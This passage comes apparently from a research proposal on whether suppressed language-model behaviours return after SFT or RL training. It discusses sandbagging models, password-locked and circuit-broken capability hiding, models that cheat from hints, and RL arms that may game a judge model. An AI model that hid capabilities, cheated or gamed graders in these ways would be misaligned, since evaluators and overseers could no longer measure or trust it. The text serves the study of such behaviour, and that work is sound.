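Researchers can also remove the parts of a network that seem to suppress a behaviour. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for these parts among the attention heads. They measured which heads' outputs varied together across questions, and grouped heads that were strongly connected when the model answered honestly. When the model was told to fail, some heads lost many of the connections within their group. The researchers set those heads' outputs to zero at the last token of the prompt.

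In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model told to answer wrongly, switching off selected attention heads raised accuracy on MMLU from about 24% to 53%. Switching off the same number of random heads left it at about 22%. This is good evidence that the ability survived, because removing parts of a network is unlikely to create a new ability. A failure wouldn't show that the ability was gone, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong heads or the suppression may be spread across other parts of the network.

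### Different tests succeed on different models

Niyigaba and colleagues also compared several tests on Mistral models that had the same ability hidden in one of two ways. Some were password-locked, and others, called circuit-broken, were password-locked and then trained again so that their internal activity, as well as their answers, would differ when the password was missing. The table shows accuracy in percent without the password. "Base" and "instruct" are the versions of Mistral before and after its developers trained it to follow instructions.

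| Test | Base, locked | Base, circuit-broken | Instruct, locked | Instruct, circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 26.8 | 51.4 | 28.1 |
| Starting the answer | 57.0 | 60.8 | 50.3 | 25.4 |
| Noise | 15.6 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 0.1 |
| Switching off chosen heads | 57.6 | 61.1 | 51.4 | 36.8 |
| SFT with LoRA | 39.2 | 55.2 | 21.5 | 34.0 |
| SFT on all weights | 28.2 | 58.4 | 17.8 | 29.4 |

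In the base model, five examples in the prompt restored the ability when it was password-locked, but the circuit-broken version still scored close to chance. A researcher who ran only this test might conclude that circuit-breaking had removed the ability. Starting the answer for the model restored the ability in both cases.

By the five-shot prompting test, the circuit-broken base model had lost more ability than the locked model, yet SFT restored more of the circuit-broken model's ability. The SFT results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points for the locked model with LoRA. Which model's ability counts as more hidden therefore depends on the test.

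The results also depend on the starting model. Prefilling worked on the circuit-broken base model but not on the circuit-broken instruct model, although the researchers describe the same hiding procedure for both.

Nearly every test can fail to detect an ability that a model still has. Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken models, which answered almost as well as the original when given the password. Without the password, grafting recovered none of the lost performance, and neither fine-tuning nor any of the other edits they compared recovered more than 19% of it. Removing the matrices added by the circuit-breaking stage returned the models to a plain password lock. They suggest that circuit-breaking redirects the internal activity again at later layers, which undoes any fixed edit made at earlier layers.

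The scoring method can also mislead researchers. When Le and colleagues tried grafting on a circuit-broken model that another group had released, it seemed to recover 89% of the loss if they looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%.

Results from several tests are therefore more informative than any one score. Suppose an SFT checkpoint and an RL checkpoint show a behaviour equally rarely. If every test brings it back more strongly in the SFT checkpoint, SFT has probably left it more accessible than RL has. If prefilling is better at bringing it back in one checkpoint and prompting is better in the other, the two methods have hidden the behaviour differently. There may then be no clear answer to which method removed more of it.

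Running more tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If eight independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 34%. Researchers should therefore also run each test on a model that never had the behaviour, and repeat any test that produces a single surprising success.

### Savings, and the model that never had the behaviour

Recovery training is the most powerful of these tests, but the hardest to interpret, because training can teach a behaviour as well as restore it. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a single correct answer. This restored the hidden ability in every model that had one, but it also raised some scores by about 10 percentage points in models with no hidden ability. In tic-tac-toe, most models scored nearly 100%. Their opponent always made the same moves, so they could win every game by repeating the moves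 in the training example.

The remedy is to give the same training to a model that never had the behaviour and compare how much each one needs. Psychologists call the difference savings. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied memory in the nineteenth century, found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it. For a suppressed behaviour, savings can be defined as

$$S = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{suppressed}}}{N_{\text{never}}}$$

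where each $N$ is the number of training examples a model needs to reach a chosen rate of the behaviour. If the suppressed model needs 400 examples and the model that never had the behaviour needs 4,000, savings are 1 − 400/4,000 = 0.90. The suppressed model has skipped nine-tenths of the learning, so much of what it needs must have survived. If both models need 400 examples, savings are zero, and the training may have taught the behaviour from the beginning. Someone who tested only the suppressed model would see the same fast recovery in both cases.

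Savings can also be negative. In He and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, the untouched model gave harmful answers 13% of the time after training on 2,000 examples. The model suppressed with SFT needed more than 12,000 to reach that rate, so its savings were below −5. As with any slow recovery, the cause could be removal or learned resistance.

The comparison model should also go through the suppression training, so that both models have the resistance but only one previously had the behaviour. With SFT, researchers can simply train it on the same example answers. GRPO would hardly change a model that never misbehaves, so that model may not acquire the same resistance.

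Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, used this kind of matched history to study invented facts in a small Qwen model. One version learned the correct facts. Another saw the same names and possible answers, but never the facts that linked them. A third learned wrong answers to the same questions. All three then trained on about 3,000 other new facts, which made the earlier learning fade, before Zhou taught them all the correct facts.

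The version that had previously learned a fact relearned it faster than the version that had been shown only its parts, by about 18% of the updates needed to learn a completely new fact. The version that had learned a wrong answer had no head start, so practice with the question did not explain the faster relearning.

Zhou could not make the facts disappear completely without breaking the model. When relearning began, the model still slightly favoured answers it had once known, but the advantage in relearning remained after adjusting for this head start. Comparisons of suppressed checkpoints have the same problem whenever the checkpoints show the behaviour at different rates before relearning.

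Plantinga and colleagues also found modest savings. Their speech models relearned a lost first language 14% faster than models never trained on it, and also faster than models first trained on a related language. When the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never learned the language, much or all of the advantage disappeared. The probes had found traces of the language in these same layers, so the two tests support each other.

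Another way to tell whether retraining restores a behaviour or teaches it afresh is to test the model on material left out of the retraining. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some supposedly removed facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level, so the retraining must have restored access to facts it did not teach. This test works well for separate facts but badly for habits, because a model taught to obey one kind of hint may start obeying another kind even if it never did so before.

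Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used RL with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. They tested this on arithmetic with checkpoints from the training of OLMo, an open language model. At the end of the main pretraining stage, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points, compared with about 80 for rewards based on correctness. After a little more training, on more selective data, random rewards raised it by 27 points.

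If random rewards brought back a suppressed behaviour, that would be strong evidence that the model already had what it needed to produce it. But the method is erratic. The 27-point average came from four successful runs out of eight, and random rewards lowered accuracy at some later checkpoints. Failing to bring the behaviour back would therefore be only weak evidence that it had been removed.

### Recovery training by SFT or by RL

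Recovery training uses either SFT or RL, and the choice can change which checkpoint appears more durable. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report a suppressed coding ability that did not recover under RL but returned within about 100 steps of SFT. If they had used only RL, they could have mistaken the hidden ability for a missing one.

RL stalls during recovery, as it does during suppression, when the answers it would reward never appear. Suppose two checkpoints both show no bad answers in 1,000 samples, but their true rates are one in 2,000 and one in a million. During recovery training with 10,000 sampled answers, the first checkpoint will produce about five bad answers for RL to reward, and the second will almost certainly produce none. RL recovery would then mostly measure how rare the behaviour has become, and it would make the suppression look far more durable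 in the second checkpoint even if both contain the same mechanism for the behaviour.

Using SFT to recover the behaviour avoids this problem because it supplies the bad answers, but it may bias the comparison. A checkpoint suppressed by SFT has just learned to imitate prepared text, so it might respond more readily to further prepared text than an RL checkpoint would. The source of the recovery examples also matters, since examples in the model's original style might restore a behaviour unusually fast, as training on a model's own ordinary answers sometimes did.

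He and colleagues used only SFT to recover the suppressed behaviour, so their results show how well each kind of suppression withstands SFT. The harmful answers that returned slowly after GRPO might have returned at a different speed under RL that rewarded them.

Researchers can test for such a bias by using both SFT and RL to retrain the behaviour in SFT-suppressed checkpoints, RL-suppressed checkpoints and matching models that never had it. If the behaviour returns sooner in the SFT-suppressed checkpoints under both methods, the difference probably lies in the checkpoints. If each checkpoint recovers the behaviour sooner under the method that suppressed it, the result depends on whether the recovery method matches the suppression method. If the behaviour is too rare for RL to reinforce, a few SFT examples could restart it, as long as every model receives the same ones.

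## An experiment that separates method, data and settings

To tell the three views apart, researchers need to vary the training method, the source of the answers and the training settings separately, and then measure how fast a suppressed behaviour returns during recovery training. Existing comparisons either change more than one of these three factors at once or stop before recovery training.

### The starting model

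Every training condition starts from the same saved copy of a model organism. The model's unwanted behaviour should be common but not certain, so that RL has some good behaviour to reward. If a model cheats in 70% of its attempts at a prompt, a group of eight answers contains both cheating and honest ones 94% of the time. Some of the hidden-objectives models cheat 98.5% of the time, and at that rate only 11% of groups contain both.

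The model should cheat in some, but not all, of its answers to each question. If it always cheated on 70% of questions and never on the rest, its average rate would be 70%, but all its answers to any one question would get the same score and GRPO would learn nothing. Researchers should therefore sample perhaps 32 answers to each prompt and keep prompts with a cheating rate between about 20% and 90%. To plant this mixed behaviour, they could pair hinted questions with cheating answers in 70% of the training examples and honest ones in the other 30%, and stop before the model memorises which questions had cheating answers. They should train all the weights, because behaviours planted with low-rank LoRA disappear too easily.

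They also need to check that the behaviour survives unrelated training. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning a model to expose a hidden behaviour can erase it instead, which looks like success. Even the sturdier backdoors in the pirate experiments lost about a quarter of their strength, on average, before the model's mathematics score had dropped by 10%. A baseline arm should therefore train the model organism on unrelated answers in another model's style. If that suppresses the behaviour as much as the main arms do, the organism is too fragile to be used to compare them.

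### Four arms and a replay

The main design crosses two update rules with two sources of answers:

| | The model's own fresh answers | Fixed answers from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | SFT on own answers | SFT on off-model answers |
| Reward with a negative signal | Reward on own answers | Reward on off-model answers |

SFT on off-model answers is ordinary SFT, and reward on own answers is ordinary RL. In SFT on own answers, the model writes new answers before every update and trains only on the good ones. In reward on off-model answers, another model supplies good and bad answers in advance, and training makes the good ones more probable and the bad ones less probable. Shenfeld and colleagues used a similar design to study forgetting, but they did not suppress a behaviour and then try to bring it back.

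Comparing the two cells in a row shows the effect of the data under one update rule, and comparing the two in a column shows the effect of the update rule with one kind of data. For a fair comparison, all arms should use the same prompts, and the good answers from both sources should be equally accurate and similar in length.

The off-model answers differ from the model's own in that another model wrote them and they stay fixed during training. If the data turn out to matter, a follow-up arm could use fixed answers that the organism wrote before training. That would show whether the effect comes from who wrote the answers or from whether they change during training.

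In the left-hand column, the SFT model and the RL model will write different answers after a few updates, because each update affects what the model samples next. A difference in recovery could then come from those answers rather than directly from the update rule.

A replay arm removes this problem. Researchers record every answer in an RL run, with its score, then run SFT on a fresh copy of the model organism, using the same accepted answers in the same order, update by update. The two runs then differ only in that RL also lowers the probability of rejected answers and weights each accepted answer by its advantage. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on answers recorded from GRPO, and Shen and colleagues compared the original order with a shuffled one, but both measured forgetting rather than suppression.

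If 70% of the answers in a replayed batch are bad, SFT copies only the other 30%. Averaging the loss over those answers alone gives each one more than three times the weight it would have in an average over the whole batch. Dividing by the full batch size avoids this. Researchers can test their code by replaying all the answers, good and bad, with their recorded advantages, which should reproduce the original RL run almost exactly.

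### Why rewards on fixed answers are unstable

Reward on off-model answers is the hardest arm to train. In ordinary RL, the push against a bad answer fades as the answer becomes rare, because the model seldom samples it. Fixed bad answers keep coming back in the training data however unlikely they have become. In the three-answer model, if $p$ is the probability of the bad answer, the average pushes on its logit are

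$$\text{own answers: } -p(1-p), \qquad \text{fixed bad answers: } -(1-p).$$

When $p$ is 0.01, these are −0.0099 and −0.99. When $p$ is one in a million, the push from the model's own answers is almost zero, but the push from fixed ones is still almost −1. The loss also has no minimum at which training would stop, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. A bad answer consists mostly of ordinary words, so lowering its probability indefinitely can damage the model's ability to write good answers.

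Shenfeld et al. report that simply raising the likelihood of good answers and lowering that of bad ones was unstable, so they used SimPO. He et al. had a similar problem with gradient ascent, which trains a model to make given bad answers less likely. They combined it with ordinary training on questions without hints. Qwen3-4B then cheated by giving the planted answer on only 0.6% of questions, less often than after any other method, but it also rarely gave the right answer. Its accuracy on hinted questions was 0.7%, compared with 45.6% after SFT.

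One remedy is to stop training against a bad answer once its probability falls below a chosen floor. SimPO reduces the training pressure gradually instead. Its gradient weight falls from 0.73 when the good and bad answers are equally likely to 0.007 when the good answer is about 400 times as likely. But the pressure can also fade too early. In most of the hidden-objectives runs with DPO, a related method, the loss fell but the model kept cheating.

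Researchers should use the same remedy in both reward arms. With GRPO in one and SimPO in the other, the arms would differ in update rule as well as data. If pilot runs of this arm still damage the model, it is better to omit it. The other three arms and the replay can still separate the effects of method and data, but they can't show whether the effect of one depends on the other.

### Settings to fix and settings to vary

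RL often includes a KL penalty and SFT usually doesn't, so a difference between them can reflect the penalty rather than the training method. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences for which they knew exactly what information a good predictor had to track. They then trained the models further with rewards that ignored some of this information, and tested whether the models still represented it and whether their decisions still depended on it.

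RL with a strong KL penalty and SFT reached the same reward. After RL, the decisions depended on the ignored information as much as before, whereas after SFT the dependence was only 15% of its original strength. Yet most of the information was still there, and one part was 98% as easy to decode as before. GRPO without a penalty also stopped using the information, and the switch came at a penalty coefficient somewhere between 0.003 and 0.02. (The SFT examples came from an outside source, so that comparison changed the data as well as the penalty.)

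The simplest option is to use no KL penalty in the main arms. A later test could add the same penalty to both SFT and RL. Weight decay should also be the same in every arm, because Li and colleagues saw real erasure only with very strong weight decay over 50,000 updates.

Each arm should then run at the same three learning rates, for example $5\times10^{-6}$, $1.5\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$. Under the laws that Luo and colleagues found in small networks, when two runs have made a behaviour equally rare, the one with a third of the learning rate has gone only a third as far towards erasing it. If settings determine how close the behaviour comes to erasure, it should return most slowly in checkpoints trained at the highest rate, whatever the method or data.

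Some arms may break down at some learning rates, and finding the workable range could take many trial runs. Joshi and colleagues suggest a binary search for SFT. They start with the middle rate in a list, then try lower rates if old abilities drop by more than two points and higher rates otherwise, halving the remaining list each time. Including a final check of a larger batch size, this took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings on two of their three tasks and came within three points of the best on the third.

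For each run, researchers should record the KL divergence from the organism in both directions, the size of the weight change and how similar the model's internal activity is to the organism's. The KL measurements should use prompts that don't trigger the behaviour, because on prompts that do, most of the divergence comes from the suppression itself. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the RL and SFT models had similar accuracy on the new task, but the similarity of their internal activity to the starting model's on random Wikipedia paragraphs was 0.94 for RL and 0.56 for SFT. With these records, we could test whether any of the measurements predicts recovery better than knowing which arm a run belongs to.

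### Matching the checkpoints

He and colleagues matched the number of prompts and updates, which left some checkpoints with different rates of bad behaviour before recovery training. It is better to match the rate itself. Researchers would save a copy of the model every few updates and use the first copy in which the behaviour has fallen to a chosen target, such as 2%. A target of zero would not work, because models with very different true rates can all show no bad behaviour in a test.

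Measuring a rate of 2% takes many samples. With 200 answers, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way, as large as the rate itself. With 10,000 answers, it is about 0.3 points. He et al. used 200 of their 1,003 held-out questions. Sampling ten answers to each of the 1,003 would give about 10,000, which is enough, though the true margin would be somewhat wider because answers to the same question tend to be alike. After choosing a checkpoint, researchers should measure its rate again with new samples, since a copy can hit the target by luck.

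The checkpoints should also have similar accuracy on ordinary questions, say within 3 percentage points of each other. Otherwise we could mistake a damaged model, like the one after gradient ascent, for one whose behaviour has been well suppressed.

Matching in this way stops every run soon after the behaviour becomes rare, which may be too early for training to have begun removing it. Some runs should therefore continue for ten times as many updates. The rate of the behaviour will probably come to differ between these longer runs, so their analysis has to adjust for each run's rate at the start of recovery training. They are still the best test of whether longer training turns suppression into removal.

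### Recovery in three ways

Each matched checkpoint goes through three kinds of recovery training, each from a fresh copy:

- SFT on examples of the bad behaviour
- RL that rewards the bad behaviour
- SFT on unrelated data, such as ordinary reasoning problems

The main measure of recovery after SFT or RL is the amount of training needed to bring back half the behaviour. In the cheating experiment by He and colleagues, both the SFT and GRPO checkpoints reached this point just before 2,000 examples. The harmful answers took about 18,000 examples to reach it after SFT and had still not reached it after GRPO when the experiment ended.

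Researchers should record a run like that as "more than 18,000" and analyse it with survival methods, which medical statisticians use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Leaving such runs out would understate the durability of the most durable arms. With unrelated data, the behaviour may never come halfway back, so it is simpler to compare the rates after a fixed amount of training.

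Starting from a rate of 2% also makes RL recovery possible, since about 15% of groups of eight answers will contain at least one bad answer. RL and SFT results can't be compared example by example, because SFT copies a supplied answer while RL scores several sampled ones, so the fair comparison is between arms given the same kind of recovery training.

Recovery training should also use a low learning rate. When He and colleagues raised the rate fivefold, cheating returned so strongly after every method that their usual ranking of the methods no longer held. Smaller batches would help too, because they give more updates in which to see a difference.

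A control model that never had the behaviour goes through the same suppression and recovery training so researchers can calculate savings for each arm. This works best if the original model almost never shows the behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B is a poor choice for the cheating behaviour because it already followed about a quarter of the hints.

Researchers should run the whole experiment on one narrow behaviour, such as cheating from a hint, and one broad one, such as harmful answers after training on insecure code. In earlier experiments, only the broad behaviour returned at different speeds after SFT and RL. The two should be analysed separately, because an average could hide an effect on one of them.

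### What each view predicts

The table shows how fast the behaviour should return in each arm. "SFT speed" is the speed after SFT on off-model answers, and "RL speed" is the speed after reward on the model's own answers. Those two arms define the speeds, so the other three provide the test.

| Arm | Method decides | Data decide | Settings decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on off-model answers | SFT speed | SFT speed | Depends only on learning rate and updates |
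| SFT on own answers | SFT speed | RL speed | Same |
| Reward on own answers | RL speed | RL speed | Same |
| Reward on off-model answers | RL speed | SFT speed | Same |
| SFT on the replayed RL answers | SFT speed | RL speed | Same |
| **Result that would refute the view** | With the same answers, changing the update rule makes almost no difference | With the same update rule, changing the answers makes almost no difference | Clear gaps between arms remain after adjusting for learning rate and updates |

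Researchers should define "almost no difference" as a number before they see any results. A factor of 1.5 in the number of examples is a reasonable choice. Refuting the method view, for example, would require the whole confidence interval for the effect of the update rule to lie between a factor of 1/1.5 and 1.5. A statistically non-significant result would not be enough, since a small experiment can easily miss a large effect. Li and colleagues set a good example by fixing their predictions and criteria before each batch of runs.

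If SFT on the model's own answers recovers at RL speed but the replay recovers at SFT speed, neither the method view nor the data view fits as it stands. That pattern would suggest that the answers have to come from the model being trained, since the replayed answers came from a model that gradually became different from it.

The suppressed behaviour might also recover equally fast after ordinary SFT and ordinary RL, as cheating did. Method and data could still both have effects that cancel out. For example, training on the model's own answers might double the number of examples needed for recovery, while the negative signal halved it. The crossed design would detect this because one of the other two arms would then need four times as many examples as the other.

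### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers run the four main arms and count the SFT examples needed to restore half the behaviour. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Off-model answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 400 | 1,100 |
| Reward | 450 | 1,200 |

Ratios matter more than differences here, so the right average is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of two numbers. The effect of the data is

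$$\frac{\sqrt{1{,}100\times1{,}200}}{\sqrt{400\times450}} = \frac{1{,}149}{424} \approx 2.7,$$

and the effect of the method is

$$\frac{\sqrt{450\times1{,}200}}{\sqrt{400\times1{,}100}} = \frac{735}{663} \approx 1.1.$$

The behaviour takes 2.7 times as many examples to restore when it was suppressed with the model's own answers, while the choice between SFT and reward barely changes the number of examples needed. The data has nearly the same effect under SFT (2.75 times) as under reward (2.67 times). These results would support the data view. The case would be stronger if the replay arm needed about 1,100 examples to restore the behaviour, but if it needed 450, that would suggest the answers must be fresh.

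The second invented table shows an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the other.

| | Off-model answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 400 | 420 |
| Reward | 430 | 1,600 |

The same calculation now gives an average effect of about 2.0 for both data and method, as if each mattered on its own. But changing only the data raises the number from 400 to 420, and changing only the method raises it to 430. Changing both raises it fourfold. To measure the interaction, researchers divide the effect of the data under reward by its effect under SFT:

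$$\frac{1{,}600/430}{420/400} \approx 3.5.$$

A value of 1 would mean no interaction. In this example, neither the method nor the data alone would decide the outcome, because the durable suppression needs both. The cheating results from He and colleagues show a similar pattern, with bad openings in place of the model's own answers.

### How many runs the experiment needs

Training runs with identical settings can give different results, because the random seed changes the order of the data and the answers the model samples. Suppose the natural logarithm of the number of examples has a standard deviation of 0.4 across seeds, so that a typical run differs from the average by a factor of about 1.5. With $n$ seeds per arm, the four arms together estimate the effect of method or data with a standard error of $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on the log scale. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual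 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. The smallest detectable factor is therefore

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2.8\times0.4}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

The table gives this factor for different numbers of seeds. An interaction has twice the standard error, and a comparison of just two arms, such as the replay and the RL run it copies, has about 1.4 times.

| Seeds per arm | Method or data | Replay against RL | Interaction |
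|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

With three seeds, the number used for He and colleagues' main results, the experiment could detect only effects of method or data of about 1.9-fold or more (about 2.1-fold with the usual small-sample correction). Detecting a 1.5-fold effect would take about eight seeds, and detecting a 1.5-fold interaction would take about 31.

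In the first invented example, eight seeds would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.46 for the effect of the method, just narrow enough to rule out a 1.5-fold effect. Three seeds would give an interval of 0.70 to 1.74, which is too wide to rule out the method view.

Researchers can vary the learning rate without tripling the number of runs. Three seeds at each of three rates give nine runs per arm, and researchers can pool them to estimate the effects of method and data, provided those effects are similar at all three rates. Five arms and two behaviours require 90 suppression runs. Comparing the highest learning rate with the lowest across all five arms would detect about a 1.5-fold effect for each behaviour. Controls that never had the behaviour, with three seeds per arm at the middle rate, add 30 runs. The total is 120 suppression runs and, with three kinds of recovery training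 for each checkpoint, 360 recovery runs. This excludes pilots, the baseline for fragility and the longer runs.

The standard deviation of 0.4 is an assumption, and pilot runs should check it. If the true value were 0.8, detecting the same effects would take four times as many seeds.

### How the experiment could mislead

The biggest risk is that the organism differs from a model that acquired its fault naturally. Researchers usually plant behaviours with SFT. A habit learned by copying examples may be unusually easy to remove by copying better ones, and recovery training on the original examples may bring it back unusually fast. Behaviours such as cheating on tests can also arise during RL, where they appear in the model's own answers. At least one organism should therefore learn its behaviour through RL that rewards that behaviour. Because small choices in planting can have large effects,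 each seed should start from a separately trained organism, and every arm should use the same set of organisms.

Floor effects could return despite the matching. Of two checkpoints that both cheat 2% of the time, one might cheat every time on a few questions and almost never on the others, while the other cheats occasionally on all of them. The first would give RL recovery hardly any mixed groups to learn from, so researchers should compare the rates for individual prompts as well as the averages. They could also give the model the organism's own reasoning up to the final answer and measure the probability of the planted letter, which works even when sampling never produces that letter.

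For behaviours without a clear right answer, a judge model has to score the answers. If the same judge supplies the rewards and measures the result, the RL arms may learn to produce answers that this particular judge scores highly, and the matching will fail unnoticed. This may have happened in He and colleagues' experiment with harmful answers, where only the judge that supplied the rewards rated the two checkpoints as nearly equal at the start. A different judge should therefore do the matching and the final evaluation.

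People should label a few hundred answers from each arm to check that the judge makes similar mistakes in all of them. Changing the judge is not enough, because some judges are erratic. Nemotron rated 13% of the untouched model's answers as harmful, then 48% after the model was trained on 500 examples of insecure code and 29% after 18,000. Qwen3-235B's figures for the same stages were 1%, 18% and 30%.

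Finally, an experiment with hundreds of runs will probably use small models, which may not behave like large ones. He and colleagues found that insecure code produced only weak misalignment in Qwen3-4B. A smaller experiment on a larger model could keep just three arms: SFT on off-model answers, SFT on own answers, and reward on own answers. If the data effect were really 2.7-fold, eight seeds per arm would be more than enough to detect it again.
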